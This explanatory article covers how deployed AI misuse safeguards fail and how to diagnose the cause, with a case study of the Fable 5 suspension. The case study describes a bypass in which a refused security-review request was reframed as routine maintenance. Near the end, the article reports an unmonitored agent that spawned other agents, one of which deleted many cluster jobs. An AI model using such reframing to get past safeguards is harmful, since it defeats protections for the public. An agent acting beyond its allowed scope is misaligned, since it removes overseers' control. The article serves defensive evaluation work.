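# Why a deployed AI safeguard failed: telling defects, misconfiguration and adaptive evasion apart

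## How deployed safeguards work and the ways they can fail

Companies that offer AI systems to the public use safeguards to try to stop misuse, meaning harmful use of a system by a person. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, describes safeguards in its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* as technical interventions that prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions. Common safeguards are training the model to refuse, classifiers that scan inputs and outputs, account monitoring, and limits on who may use the most capable models. The safeguard stack is all the safeguards that a request and its answer pass through.

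No set of safeguards stops every harmful answer. When one gets through, someone has to find out why, because the possible causes need very different fixes. The answer itself gives little evidence of the cause. The same text could have reached the user because a classifier did not run on that product, because it ran with outdated settings, because a bug discarded its result, or because someone kept trying until they found a wording it does not catch.

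### The path of one request

Suppose a user asks a chat assistant for help with growing a dangerous virus. One safeguard is the model itself, which developers train on requests it should decline so that it refuses them or gives a harmless partial reply. The model receives the whole conversation, and its decision is the text it writes, so there is no score and usually no record apart from the answer. What the model refuses can also differ between users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company's GPT-6 Astra model refuses a broader range of risky cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk. An investigator who repeats a request from a clean test account may therefore get a different answer even though nothing is broken.

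The request also goes to an input classifier. Safety classifiers like this one are models that score text or images for harm, so that the system can block whatever scores above a threshold. Running a large classifier on all traffic is expensive, so developers often split the work into two stages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a stack in which a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model, the "safety reasoner", determines which threat category, if any, the response falls into and blocks high-risk responses.

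*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable design from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The first stage is a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads numbers the main model already computes as it writes, so it adds almost no computation. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal. The second stage therefore cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges it received. The split matters for diagnosis because the second stage has no record of a harmful exchange that the first stage fails to escalate, which can look exactly as if the safeguard never ran.

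An output classifier scores the answer while the model is still writing it. An answer can look harmless without its question, so the classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues built score the two together, a few words at a time, and a single flag stops the rest of the answer. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check determines whether to block or resume it. The classifiers that trigger this pause also read the model's internal numbers, and OpenAI trains them separately for each model because the patterns in those numbers differ. It would be easy to overlook a classifier paired with the wrong model.

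Users may see either a reply or a refusal after a block. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, when a biology classifier fires on Claude Fable 5, the system sends the request to a less capable model, which then replies. Someone who sees only that reply could think the classifier missed the request. Refusals are ambiguous too. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* explains that a classifier block and a refusal by the model itself both reach the customer's software with the stop reason "refusal", and that a separate field names the classifier if one fired. A useful internal log entry would also include the score, the threshold in force, the classifier version and the action that followed.

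Account monitoring examines an account's history over time as well as single messages. This matters because a person can assemble something harmful from steps that are each permissible. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), these offline classifiers can outperform real-time ones because no user is waiting, which allows stronger classifiers to be used. Monitoring flags accounts for possible enforcement. Under the procedure in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), an account that reaches a defined level of risk may go to automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. The company may then add monitoring, tighten the blocking, restrict access or ban the account. Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier for each end user. Without these identifiers, the traffic of many people can look like the behaviour of one customer.

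So one layer can miss something without the whole stack failing. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI says it worries less about a single response that gets past one layer, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps. This is a hypothesis about attackers, and it applies less where one answer is enough to do harm.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

The threshold is the score at which a classifier's verdict changes from allow to block. It is hard to choose because the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap. For example, a virology student's question can score higher than a vaguely worded request from someone with bad intentions. The detection rate is the share of harmful requests that the classifier blocks. A blocked harmless request is a false positive, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the classifier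 blocks.

Take an invented classifier that gives scores between 0 and 1, and send it 100 harmful and 10,000 harmless requests.

| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests let through | Harmless requests blocked | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70 | 30 | 10 | 70% | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 85 | 15 | 50 | 85% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 5 | 300 | 95% | 3% |

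Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 catches 25 more harmful requests and blocks 290 more harmless ones, without changing the classifier. If only one request in 10,000 were harmful, the lowest threshold would block about 300 harmless requests for each harmful one it caught.

Developers therefore often fix the false positive rate first and accept the detection rate that results. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds for most of their comparisons so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The first version of the system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations. Cunningham and colleagues judged that this increase, together with the computing cost, limited its use in practice. Anthropic gave more weight to detection for Fable 5. *Redeploying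 Fable 5* describes a deliberately wide "safety margin", in which the classifiers block some requests that the company knows are probably benign.

In tests for OpenAI by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal, up from 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But the share of benign requests that got through also fell, from 99% to 95.3%. More than a threshold changed between the two models, so these differences do not show the effect of a threshold change alone. Even with the safeguards in place, about one in six of the marked requests got a substantive answer, though SecureBio has noted that such answers vary a good deal in how risky they are. One harmful answer is therefore not enough to show that a safeguard is broken.

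Several layers can do much better than one if they err on different requests. Two layers that each miss 10% of harmful requests will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same requests. For this reason, OpenAI trains Astra's refusals in biology separately from its classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and a conventional classifier agreed less closely than those of two conventional classifiers, which helps explain why combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers.

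### Repeated tries

People who want a harmful answer seldom ask once. If one try succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tries all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability of at least one success is what remains:

$$P(\text{at least one success in } n \text{ tries}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

At the lowest threshold in the table, the classifier misses 5% of harmful requests. If someone sends twenty different harmful requests, the chance that at least one gets through is about 64% (1 − 0.95^20). A string of failures before a success is therefore weak evidence of skill, because someone who succeeds on the twentieth try may have learned nothing about the classifier.

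The same arithmetic applies to rare faults. Suppose a classifier fails to return a verdict once in 10,000 requests. A tester who sends 100 requests has about a 1% chance of seeing the fault, but the chance of it occurring at least once in 50,000 requests of ordinary traffic is over 99%.

The formula holds only if tries are independent and *p* is constant, and real attempts can break both conditions. Resending the same text to a classifier that always gives it the same score does not add an independent try. A person who learns from each block raises *p* as they go. OpenAI tests Astra against attackers who adapt in this way over several turns, and counts the model as successful at a budget of *n* attempts only if it avoids unsafe help in all of them. Results from such a test need not follow the formula, and an attacker success rate that rises much faster than the formula predicts suggests adaptation.

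### Seven explanations for an apparent failure

The simplest explanation for an apparent safeguard failure is that the output wasn't harmful. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on OpenAI's test for hateful content, down from its predecessor's 0.943. OpenAI traced the lower score to requests to translate text that contained disallowed content. Translating such text does not break the company's policy.

A harmful answer may also fall outside the safeguard's scope, the set of harmful requests its designers built it to stop. UK AISI makes a written statement of requirements the first step in evaluating safeguards. Without one, there is no settled way to decide whether an answer counts as a failure. Anthropic set a narrow scope for the protections it added to Claude Opus 4. They target help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, especially extended help over many steps, and are not meant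 to stop other harms or withhold single facts that are commonly available. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. The protections are aimed at universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests, rather than at every jailbreak.

A coverage gap is a route through the product on which the safeguard does not run. Some gaps are deliberate and public. For example, OpenAI does not run Astra's misalignment monitor on one of its older programming interfaces. This monitor, which is separate from the one for misuse, checks whether the model is acting beyond its user's instructions. Anthropic exempts some vetted customers from its real-time classifiers. A deliberate exemption and a forgotten route can look the same in the logs, so the investigator also needs the list of exemptions.

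Misconfiguration means a sound safeguard running with the wrong settings, version or policy. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration issue in the version it supplied kept the institute from verifying the final setup. An implementation defect is an error in the safeguard itself or in the code that connects it to the system. For example, the code might release answers unchecked when a classifier is down instead of returning an error. Anthropic regards a period of unchecked answers as comparable to, and somewhat worse than, one in which a universal jailbreak is available.

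In the remaining cases, the safeguard ran as its designers intended. An ordinary miss is a harmful request that the safeguard fails to catch even though nobody tailored the request to evade it. Adaptive evasion means getting past a safeguard by changing requests in response to how it behaves. The table lists what each of the seven explanations predicts. In the table, "replay" means rerunning a logged request under known conditions to see whether the verdict changes.

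| Explanation | What the investigator should see | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing harmful was released | The full answer contains no harmful help, or a weaker fallback model gave a harmless reply | None to the safeguard; correct the grading or the incident report |
| Outside the scope | The answer is harmful, but the written policy does not cover the request | Widen the policy and build for it, or accept the risk openly |
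| Coverage gap | No trace of the safeguard on this route; it blocks the same request on another route | Extend the safeguard to the route |
| Misconfiguration | The safeguard ran with a threshold, version or policy other than the approved one; replay with the approved one blocks the request | Restore the settings and add an alarm for changes |
| Implementation defect | The settings are right, but the verdict is missing, garbled or ignored, as when a score above the threshold precedes a released answer | Fix the code and add a test for the fault |
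| Ordinary miss | Everything ran correctly and the score fell below the threshold; the same request in plain words also gets through | Retrain on similar cases, or lower the threshold |
| Adaptive evasion | Everything ran correctly; the safeguard blocks the plain request, and earlier attempts show changes that follow its verdicts | Train against the whole technique and act on the accounts involved |

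These can occur together. A person who probes a product may discover a coverage gap, in which case both descriptions apply, but closing the gap comes first because anyone else can use it. The last row is also less reliable when someone copies a jailbreak from a public forum, because another person did the adapting elsewhere and the copier leaves no trail of failed attempts.

Mistaking one row for another can lead a team to make the wrong repair. Retraining a classifier does nothing on a route where it never ran, and it has side effects everywhere else. Anthropic tested retraining on about 16,000 prompts from earlier attack exercises. Training on variations of the earlier half cut the success rate of attacks in the later half from 11% to 0.53%. A new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes to make and an hour or two to evaluate, although putting it into service could take days. Retraining can work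 very well for the right fault, but false positives on one set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. A team that retrained to fix a coverage gap would add false positives, mark the incident as closed and leave the route open. Engineers can also easily make the opposite error and search for weeks for a bug behind an ordinary miss when no bug exists.

The checks that tell the seven apart start with reading what the system released and go roughly from least to most effort.

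## Checking that the safeguard really failed

Before looking for a cause, an investigator has to establish that the safeguard failed. This requires checking whether the output was harmful, whether the request fell within the safeguard's scope, and whether the output gave the user anything they couldn't already get easily. The June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5 conflated these three questions.

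Whether a safeguard failed is a separate question from how harmful the output is. Suppose a chat assistant writes a working exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a software flaw, for a well-known flaw that vendors fixed years ago. A rule against writing exploits covers this code, so the safeguard failed. The code can still damage machines that nobody has updated, but an attacker gained almost nothing because anyone could have downloaded the same thing. Now suppose the assistant writes a convincing script for a phone scam. The script is harmful, but a classifier built to stop cyberattacks did not fail by letting it through.

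### Reading the output

The first thing to check is whether the output came from the system at all. Soon after Anthropic released Fable 5, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots and claimed to have jailbroken it on topics including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. The outputs that were not from Fable 5 may have been fallback replies from the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, though Anthropic did not say so. A developer can settle the matter by finding the logged request and checking which model answered it, but outsiders have to rely on what the developer tells them.

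For a single incident, a person with the right expertise can then read the whole answer, because an answer may begin by agreeing to help but give nothing useful, or give instructions that don't work. Tests with thousands of answers are too large to check this way, so developers use automated judges, which are programs or models that label each answer as harmful or not. These judges label some harmless answers as harmful and miss some harmful ones.

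*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight judges on the same 1,040 answers, which came from an automated attack on two older open models. Human labellers counted 48 of the answers, or 4.6%, as successful attacks. The table below shows the results for four of the judges, with the last column derived from the other two.

| Judge | Successes missed, out of 48 | Other answers marked as successes, out of 992 | Success rate the judge would report |
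|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical matching | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| The classifier from HarmBench, a public test set | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |

Lexical matching, the crudest method, looks for stock refusal phrases and counts any answer without one as harmful, even if the answer is empty or is a refusal in unusual words. A team that relies on this method can spend days investigating safeguard failures that never happened.

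Of these four judges, OpenAI's moderation service came closest to the true success rate, but only because its two kinds of error roughly cancelled out. It missed most of the real successes, and 45 of the 58 answers it marked were not successes. A plausible total is therefore no reason to trust a judge's verdict on any particular answer. An investigator who picked cases from this judge's list would mostly study answers that were not successes.

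When a judge gives scores, the measured failure rate also depends on the cutoff chosen. With one judge that scored answers from 1 to 5, counting every score of 3 or more gave an attack success rate of 4.6%, while counting only the 5s gave 1.3%. Two teams using different cutoffs could therefore report very different failure rates for the same safeguard.

Judges did better in other studies. For *GuidedBench* (2025), two experts each labelled 700 answers and agreed with each other 93.4% of the time. Three language models agreed with one or other of the experts between 88.5% and 97.1% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with each other. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) includes a harder check, on prompts where the judge had rated two similar models differently. The researchers agreed with the judge on 91% of 80 answers when judging whether the answer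 was unsafe, but on only 79% of 104 answers when judging whether the model had wrongly refused a harmless request. This suggests that counts of false positives deserve at least as much suspicion as counts of failures.

Agreement with human labels is a weak measure of a judge's accuracy when harmful answers are rare. In the set of 1,040 answers, a judge that labeled everything harmless would have agreed with the human labels 95% of the time while missing every harmful answer.

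### Correcting a failure rate for the judge's errors

It is more useful to know two separate numbers. A judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it marks as harmful. Its specificity is the share of harmless answers that it marks as harmless. Let *p* be the true share of harmful answers, and *q* the share that the judge marks as harmful. The marked answers consist of harmful ones that the judge caught and harmless ones that it marked by mistake:

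$$q = \text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)$$

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

$$p = \frac{q + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for language-model judges, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval.

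Suppose a hypothetical judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 marks 8% of a safeguard's answers as harmful. The corrected rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.85, or about 3.5%. In a batch of 1,000 answers, about 35 would be harmful, and the judge would mark about 32 of those and 48 of the 965 harmless ones. More than half of the 80 apparent failures would therefore be the judge's mistakes, even though it classifies at least 90% of both harmful and harmless answers correctly.

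The correction depends heavily on the specificity. If the true specificity were 0.97, the same 8% would mean that 5.7% of answers were harmful, and if it were 0.93, only 1.2%. Teams estimate sensitivity and specificity by labelling a sample of answers by hand, and a sample of 100 harmless answers leaves an uncertainty of about two percentage points either way, enough to cover that whole range. When a judge is poor, sensitivity and specificity add up to only a little more than 1, so the denominator is close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that this makes the result unstable.

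Reusing the judge's old error rates for a new model assumes that the judge errs as often on the new model's answers as on the old model's. That may well be wrong after a change to the safeguards. If the system begins to send partial answers or fallback replies, the judge has to grade kinds of text that the labelled sample didn't include.

A reported rate of zero can be the most misleading result, because a judge that never detects a certain kind of harm will report 0% however often that harm occurs. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studied judges of AI agents that handle customers' transactions, concludes that a rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate without human labels. To check for missed harm, someone has to read a random sample of the answers that the judge passed.

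### What the safeguard should stop

Once a reader has confirmed that an answer is harmful, the next step is to compare the request with a written statement of what the safeguard is for. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* explains how to write one. The developer turns a rule for users, such as a ban on malicious cyberattacks, into a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from being able to carry out such attacks with the model. The institute also advises developers to name the kinds of attacker they have in mind and state their assumptions. These details can determine whether a jailbreak counts as a failure. If the requirement is to stop novices, a jailbreak that a novice could copy from a forum shows that the safeguard fell short of it, but one that took a team of specialists a week doesn't.

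Anthropic's statement for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers is unusually detailed. Much of cybersecurity is dual use, meaning the same work can serve attackers and defenders, so Anthropic sorts requests by how much each side stands to gain. It published the list after the model returned in July 2026.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block everything |
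| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
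| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, taking malware apart to study it | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

Anthropic also lists what these classifiers do not cover, including scams without malware, cheating in games, web scraping and cryptocurrency theft. Separate classifiers block some of these, and Anthropic doesn't consider others harmful. The classifiers also don't cover getting the model to reveal its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and Anthropic publishes those instructions itself.

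With such a table, most cases take a few minutes to check. The cybersecurity classifiers failed if the assistant helped someone write ransomware, but not if it helped someone cheat in a game. Cases involving vulnerabilities are harder because their category depends on what other models can do, which changes every few months. The same request could be high-risk in June and low-risk by December, even if the classifier and the policy stayed the same.

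An investigator also needs the version of the policy that was in force on the day of the incident, because policies change. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. In August 2026, it announced that it had rewritten the rules for which biology content is in scope and retrained the classifier on them, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Someone who sent the same health question in July and again in late August might have received a fallback in July and a full answer in August, even though the safeguard was working correctly both times.

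Scope also has a large effect on how easy a model is to jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at UK AISI, Xander Davies compared attacks on a single model. The team needed about 5 hours to find a jailbreak for biological requests within the scope of the model's strongest protections, but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. He attributed the difference to the company's deliberate investment in a narrow set of requests. He called time a rough measure, and it does depend on who is attacking and what they already know, but those factors don't easily explain a 30-fold gap when the same team attacked the same model. Scope also explains a familiar pattern in which a developer reports strong test results and people then post offensive outputs within hours of the launch. The results and the posts can both be accurate, because the posts often concern harms that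 the strongest safeguards never covered.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. The US government then learned of a report in which Amazon researchers described a way around Fable 5's safeguards. On June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

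People who had seen or heard about the evidence disagreed over how serious the finding was. Administration officials gave the most serious account, telling FOX Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the day of the order, described a narrow technique that had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The company said the government had so far given it only verbal evidence. It later said that in one case the model had also written code to demonstrate an exploit.

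The fullest description came from Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability disclosure specialist who runs Luta Security and to whom Anthropic had shown the report. She wrote in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers had used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to review the code for security problems but complied when the researchers presented the work as ordinary maintenance. They then turned its output into test scripts through several manual steps. Moussouris argued that this was not a bypass, because defenders do this kind of finding, fixing and testing every day.

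That argument is good on harm but weaker on whether the safeguard worked, because by her own account the system refused a request in one form and granted much the same thing in another. Either the refusal was a false positive or the later answer was a miss, and we can tell which only by checking the written scope.

Anthropic's main argument was that the output added little to what weaker models could already produce. It gave the same tasks to weaker models and found that many of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reported that more than 100 security experts and executives made a similar point in an open letter. But Moussouris acknowledged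 that the colleagues who signed with her had not read the Amazon report, so the letter is evidence about what other models can do in general and adds little about this technique.

The comparison is good evidence that those particular outputs gave an attacker little. It is much weaker evidence about whether the technique could unlock abilities that only Mythos 5 has, because a task that every model can complete doesn't test for them. A better test would apply the technique to vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 finds and weaker models miss. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos 5, but its published comparison covers only the findings in the report.

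The company also placed the behaviour in its safety margin of probably harmless requests. On this view, the technique got past the outer edge of what Fable 5 blocks but did not reach the harmful requests that the margin guards against. This fits the written scope for the vulnerabilities, since flaws that other models can find are classed as low-risk. It fits the exploit demonstration less well. Writing exploits is on the high-risk list, with no exception for exploits that other models can write, and Anthropic states in the same document that it blocks automatic exploit generation. Read literally, the scope makes that one output a real miss, though one of little consequence. Anthropic also published the scope only after the dispute, when it would have been easier to draw a line that fit the case.

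Evidence from outside the company is mixed. UK AISI tested the launch version before release. According to SC Media, the institute developed a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities within a few hours, and after about two days had extended it to some multi-step actions, but not to complete attacks. The institute cautioned that these results were interim and that the times did not measure Fable 5's robustness relative to other models. The narrow jailbreaks that Anthropic expected therefore did exist, and at least some were in areas closer to real attacks than the Amazon findings as Moussouris describes them. In July, after Fable 5 had returned, the non-profit FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks against it, built from publicly documented techniques. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that none worked on more than three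 quarters of the harmful requests in any domain. That was FAR.AI's threshold for a universal jailbreak, so a narrow technique like Amazon's would not have counted.

### The repair and who checked it

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report and says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the company says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic lists debugging as a benign use, so at least some of the people affected are ones the policy intends to leave alone. Moussouris had predicted this, writing that any attempt to remove the behaviour would make the model worse at defence. Anthropic didn't say how many more harmless requests are flagged, so nobody outside the company can weigh the increase against the 99%.

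The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, examined the safeguards from before and after the change, as Jacobs also reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*. Anthropic's announcement is the only source for CAISI's verdict that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published its own account. AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* mentions reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model evaluations.

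| Claim | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|
| CAISI tested the old and new safeguards | Anthropic and a press report |
| CAISI found both extraordinarily strong | Anthropic |
| Weaker models could produce the same findings | Anthropic; the open letter makes the general point |
| The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic |
| False positives rose in coding and debugging | Anthropic, against its own interest |

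The end of the export controls does little to verify these claims either. In a June 26 letter allowing a limited return of Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that diversion meant the models reaching foreign military intelligence. The department could have been satisfied about that risk without measuring how often a classifier blocks a particular technique.

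### Scoring severity

The episode led Anthropic to draft a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, which it calls Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS. Four criteria determine the score:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. Output that only an expert could sort into useful and useless scores lower.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
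- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack once they know it.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is already public gets the full score.

The sum of the four scores gives a level: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is several times more serious than the one below. Graders may raise the calculated level, for instance if no quick fix exists, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0.

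Because of this stopping rule, the first criterion can decide a case alone. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it then would have scored high, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score CJS-0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw. The Amazon finding would likewise seem to score CJS-0 if, as Anthropic says, weaker models matched everything in it, but far higher on the administration's account. The scale reduces that disagreement to one question that a third party could test, which is whether the technique unlocks anything that other models can't do.

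Developers now usually answer that question about their own products. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) object that companies grade jailbreaks against rubrics that the people reporting them often cannot see, and that a company that likes to advertise its resistance to attack has a reason to grade low. Both have reported jailbreaks to developers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several of them. They write that companies listen to FAR.AI's findings but contest their severity. They support the CJS scale and want other companies to join it. They also want developers to publish their rubrics and allow appeals to an independent expert, whom a company could overrule only with its leadership's approval. In the longer run, they want an independent clearinghouse to do the grading.

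The rule that graders can't lower a calculated level answers only part of this objection. The developer still chooses the four scores that go into the sum, and a score of zero for capability gain ends the process.

Another option is for the government to grade jailbreaks. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and score it. The score would depend on how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, whether it still works in long conversations and multi-step tasks, how dangerous the content is, and how many people could obtain it. Reproducing the finding on several models would supply the evidence that the Fable 5 dispute lacked. But a government grader could be as opaque as a company. During the suspension,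 Rep. Liccardo's office had to ask the Commerce Department in a letter (2026) what its evaluation methodology was.

A severity score indicates how urgent a response is but doesn't identify the cause, whoever assigns it. If the system answered a request it was supposed to block, there is a failure to explain, even if that answer was worthless to an attacker. A misconfigured classifier that lets through an exploit for a ten-year-old flaw could later let through a new one. An investigator who closed the case because the score was CJS-0 would leave the misconfigured classifier running.

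## Finding the layer that let the request through

Once an investigator has confirmed that the system answered a request it should have blocked, they follow that logged request through every safeguard layer, in order, to find where it got through. A complete trace shows which layers never ran and which ran but gave the wrong verdict. This can rule out several explanations before anyone tests a classifier.

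### Tracing one request

The investigator asks four questions about each layer: whether it ran, what text it received, what score it returned, and what the system did with the result. The list of layers has to come from the system's design, because a layer that never ran may leave nothing in the log. In an October 2024 plan that Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page, the first layer is a set of access controls that fit the safeguards to the customer. In a system like this, the investigator starts with the access controls, because they determine which other safeguards should have run.

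Every layer needs to log the same identifier for a given request. Otherwise, the investigator has to match entries by account and time, which is unreliable when an account sends many requests a second.

The table below shows a trace of an invented request with a blocking threshold of 0.70.

| Layer | Did it run? | What it received | Result | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access controls | Yes | Account details | Ordinary customer, no exemptions | Required every safeguard |
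| Input classifier | Yes | 6,000 of the request's 9,500 words | Score of 0.20 | Passed the request to the model |
| Model | Yes | All 9,500 words | Wrote a harmful answer | Sent it to the output classifier |
| Output classifier | Yes | The request and the whole answer | Score of 0.81 | Recorded a block but released the answer |
| Account monitoring | Yes, six hours later | The whole conversation | Flagged it | Queued the account for review |

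Two layers failed here, for different reasons. The input classifier never received 3,500 of the words, so its low score doesn't show that it would have missed the full request. Replaying the request with all 9,500 words can settle this. If the score rises above 0.70, the code that cut the text caused the miss. If it stays low, the classifier also has a weakness. The output classifier was right, but the system didn't act on its result. Repairing either fault might have stopped this request, so a team in a hurry could repair one, see the request blocked, and leave the other in place.

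The time of each verdict also matters, because an output classifier that scores the answer as it appears may block it only after the user has seen the harmful part. A log that holds only the final verdict would show this as a successful block.

Investigators can trace a request through the layers only while its records exist. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic keeps the model's prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, or up to two years if it flags a policy violation. A request that every layer missed has no flag, so its records expire first. An investigator who hears about a harmful answer six weeks later may have no records to trace.

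The records may also belong to the developer's customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) describes an arrangement that lets business customers store the activity data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Alerts go to the customer, and Anthropic's staff don't read them. The customer's security team would then have to start the trace, even though Anthropic built the classifiers.

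*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes an incident that Anthropic can't fully explain because no monitoring record exists. An employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster. The agent started other agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this. The incident involved an agent's behaviour rather than misuse by a person, but an investigator tracing a harmful answer on an unlogged route would have the same problem.

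### Cut-off text, timeouts and ignored verdicts

A classifier can read only a limited amount of text at once, and the code that calls it may drop whatever doesn't fit. The classifier can also miss attached files that are added to the conversation after it runs. In either case, the log shows a normal run with a low score, just as it would if the classifier had received the whole request and misjudged it. Engineers can tell these failures apart by having the model's server and the classifier each record a hash of the text they received, which is a short code that almost certainly changes if any part of the text changes. If the two hashes differ, the classifier and the model received different text. Some differences, such as removed formatting, are harmless, so engineers need to apply the same clean-up steps to both texts before hashing them.

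Classifiers also work under a time limit because a user is waiting. If the classifier hasn't returned a verdict by then, the system either allows the request (failing open) or blocks it (failing closed). Failing closed is safer against misuse, but users lose the product whenever the classifier goes down. Failing open avoids this by letting some requests through unchecked. If 0.1% of 10 million daily requests exceed the limit, a fail-open system lets through 10,000 unchecked requests a day.

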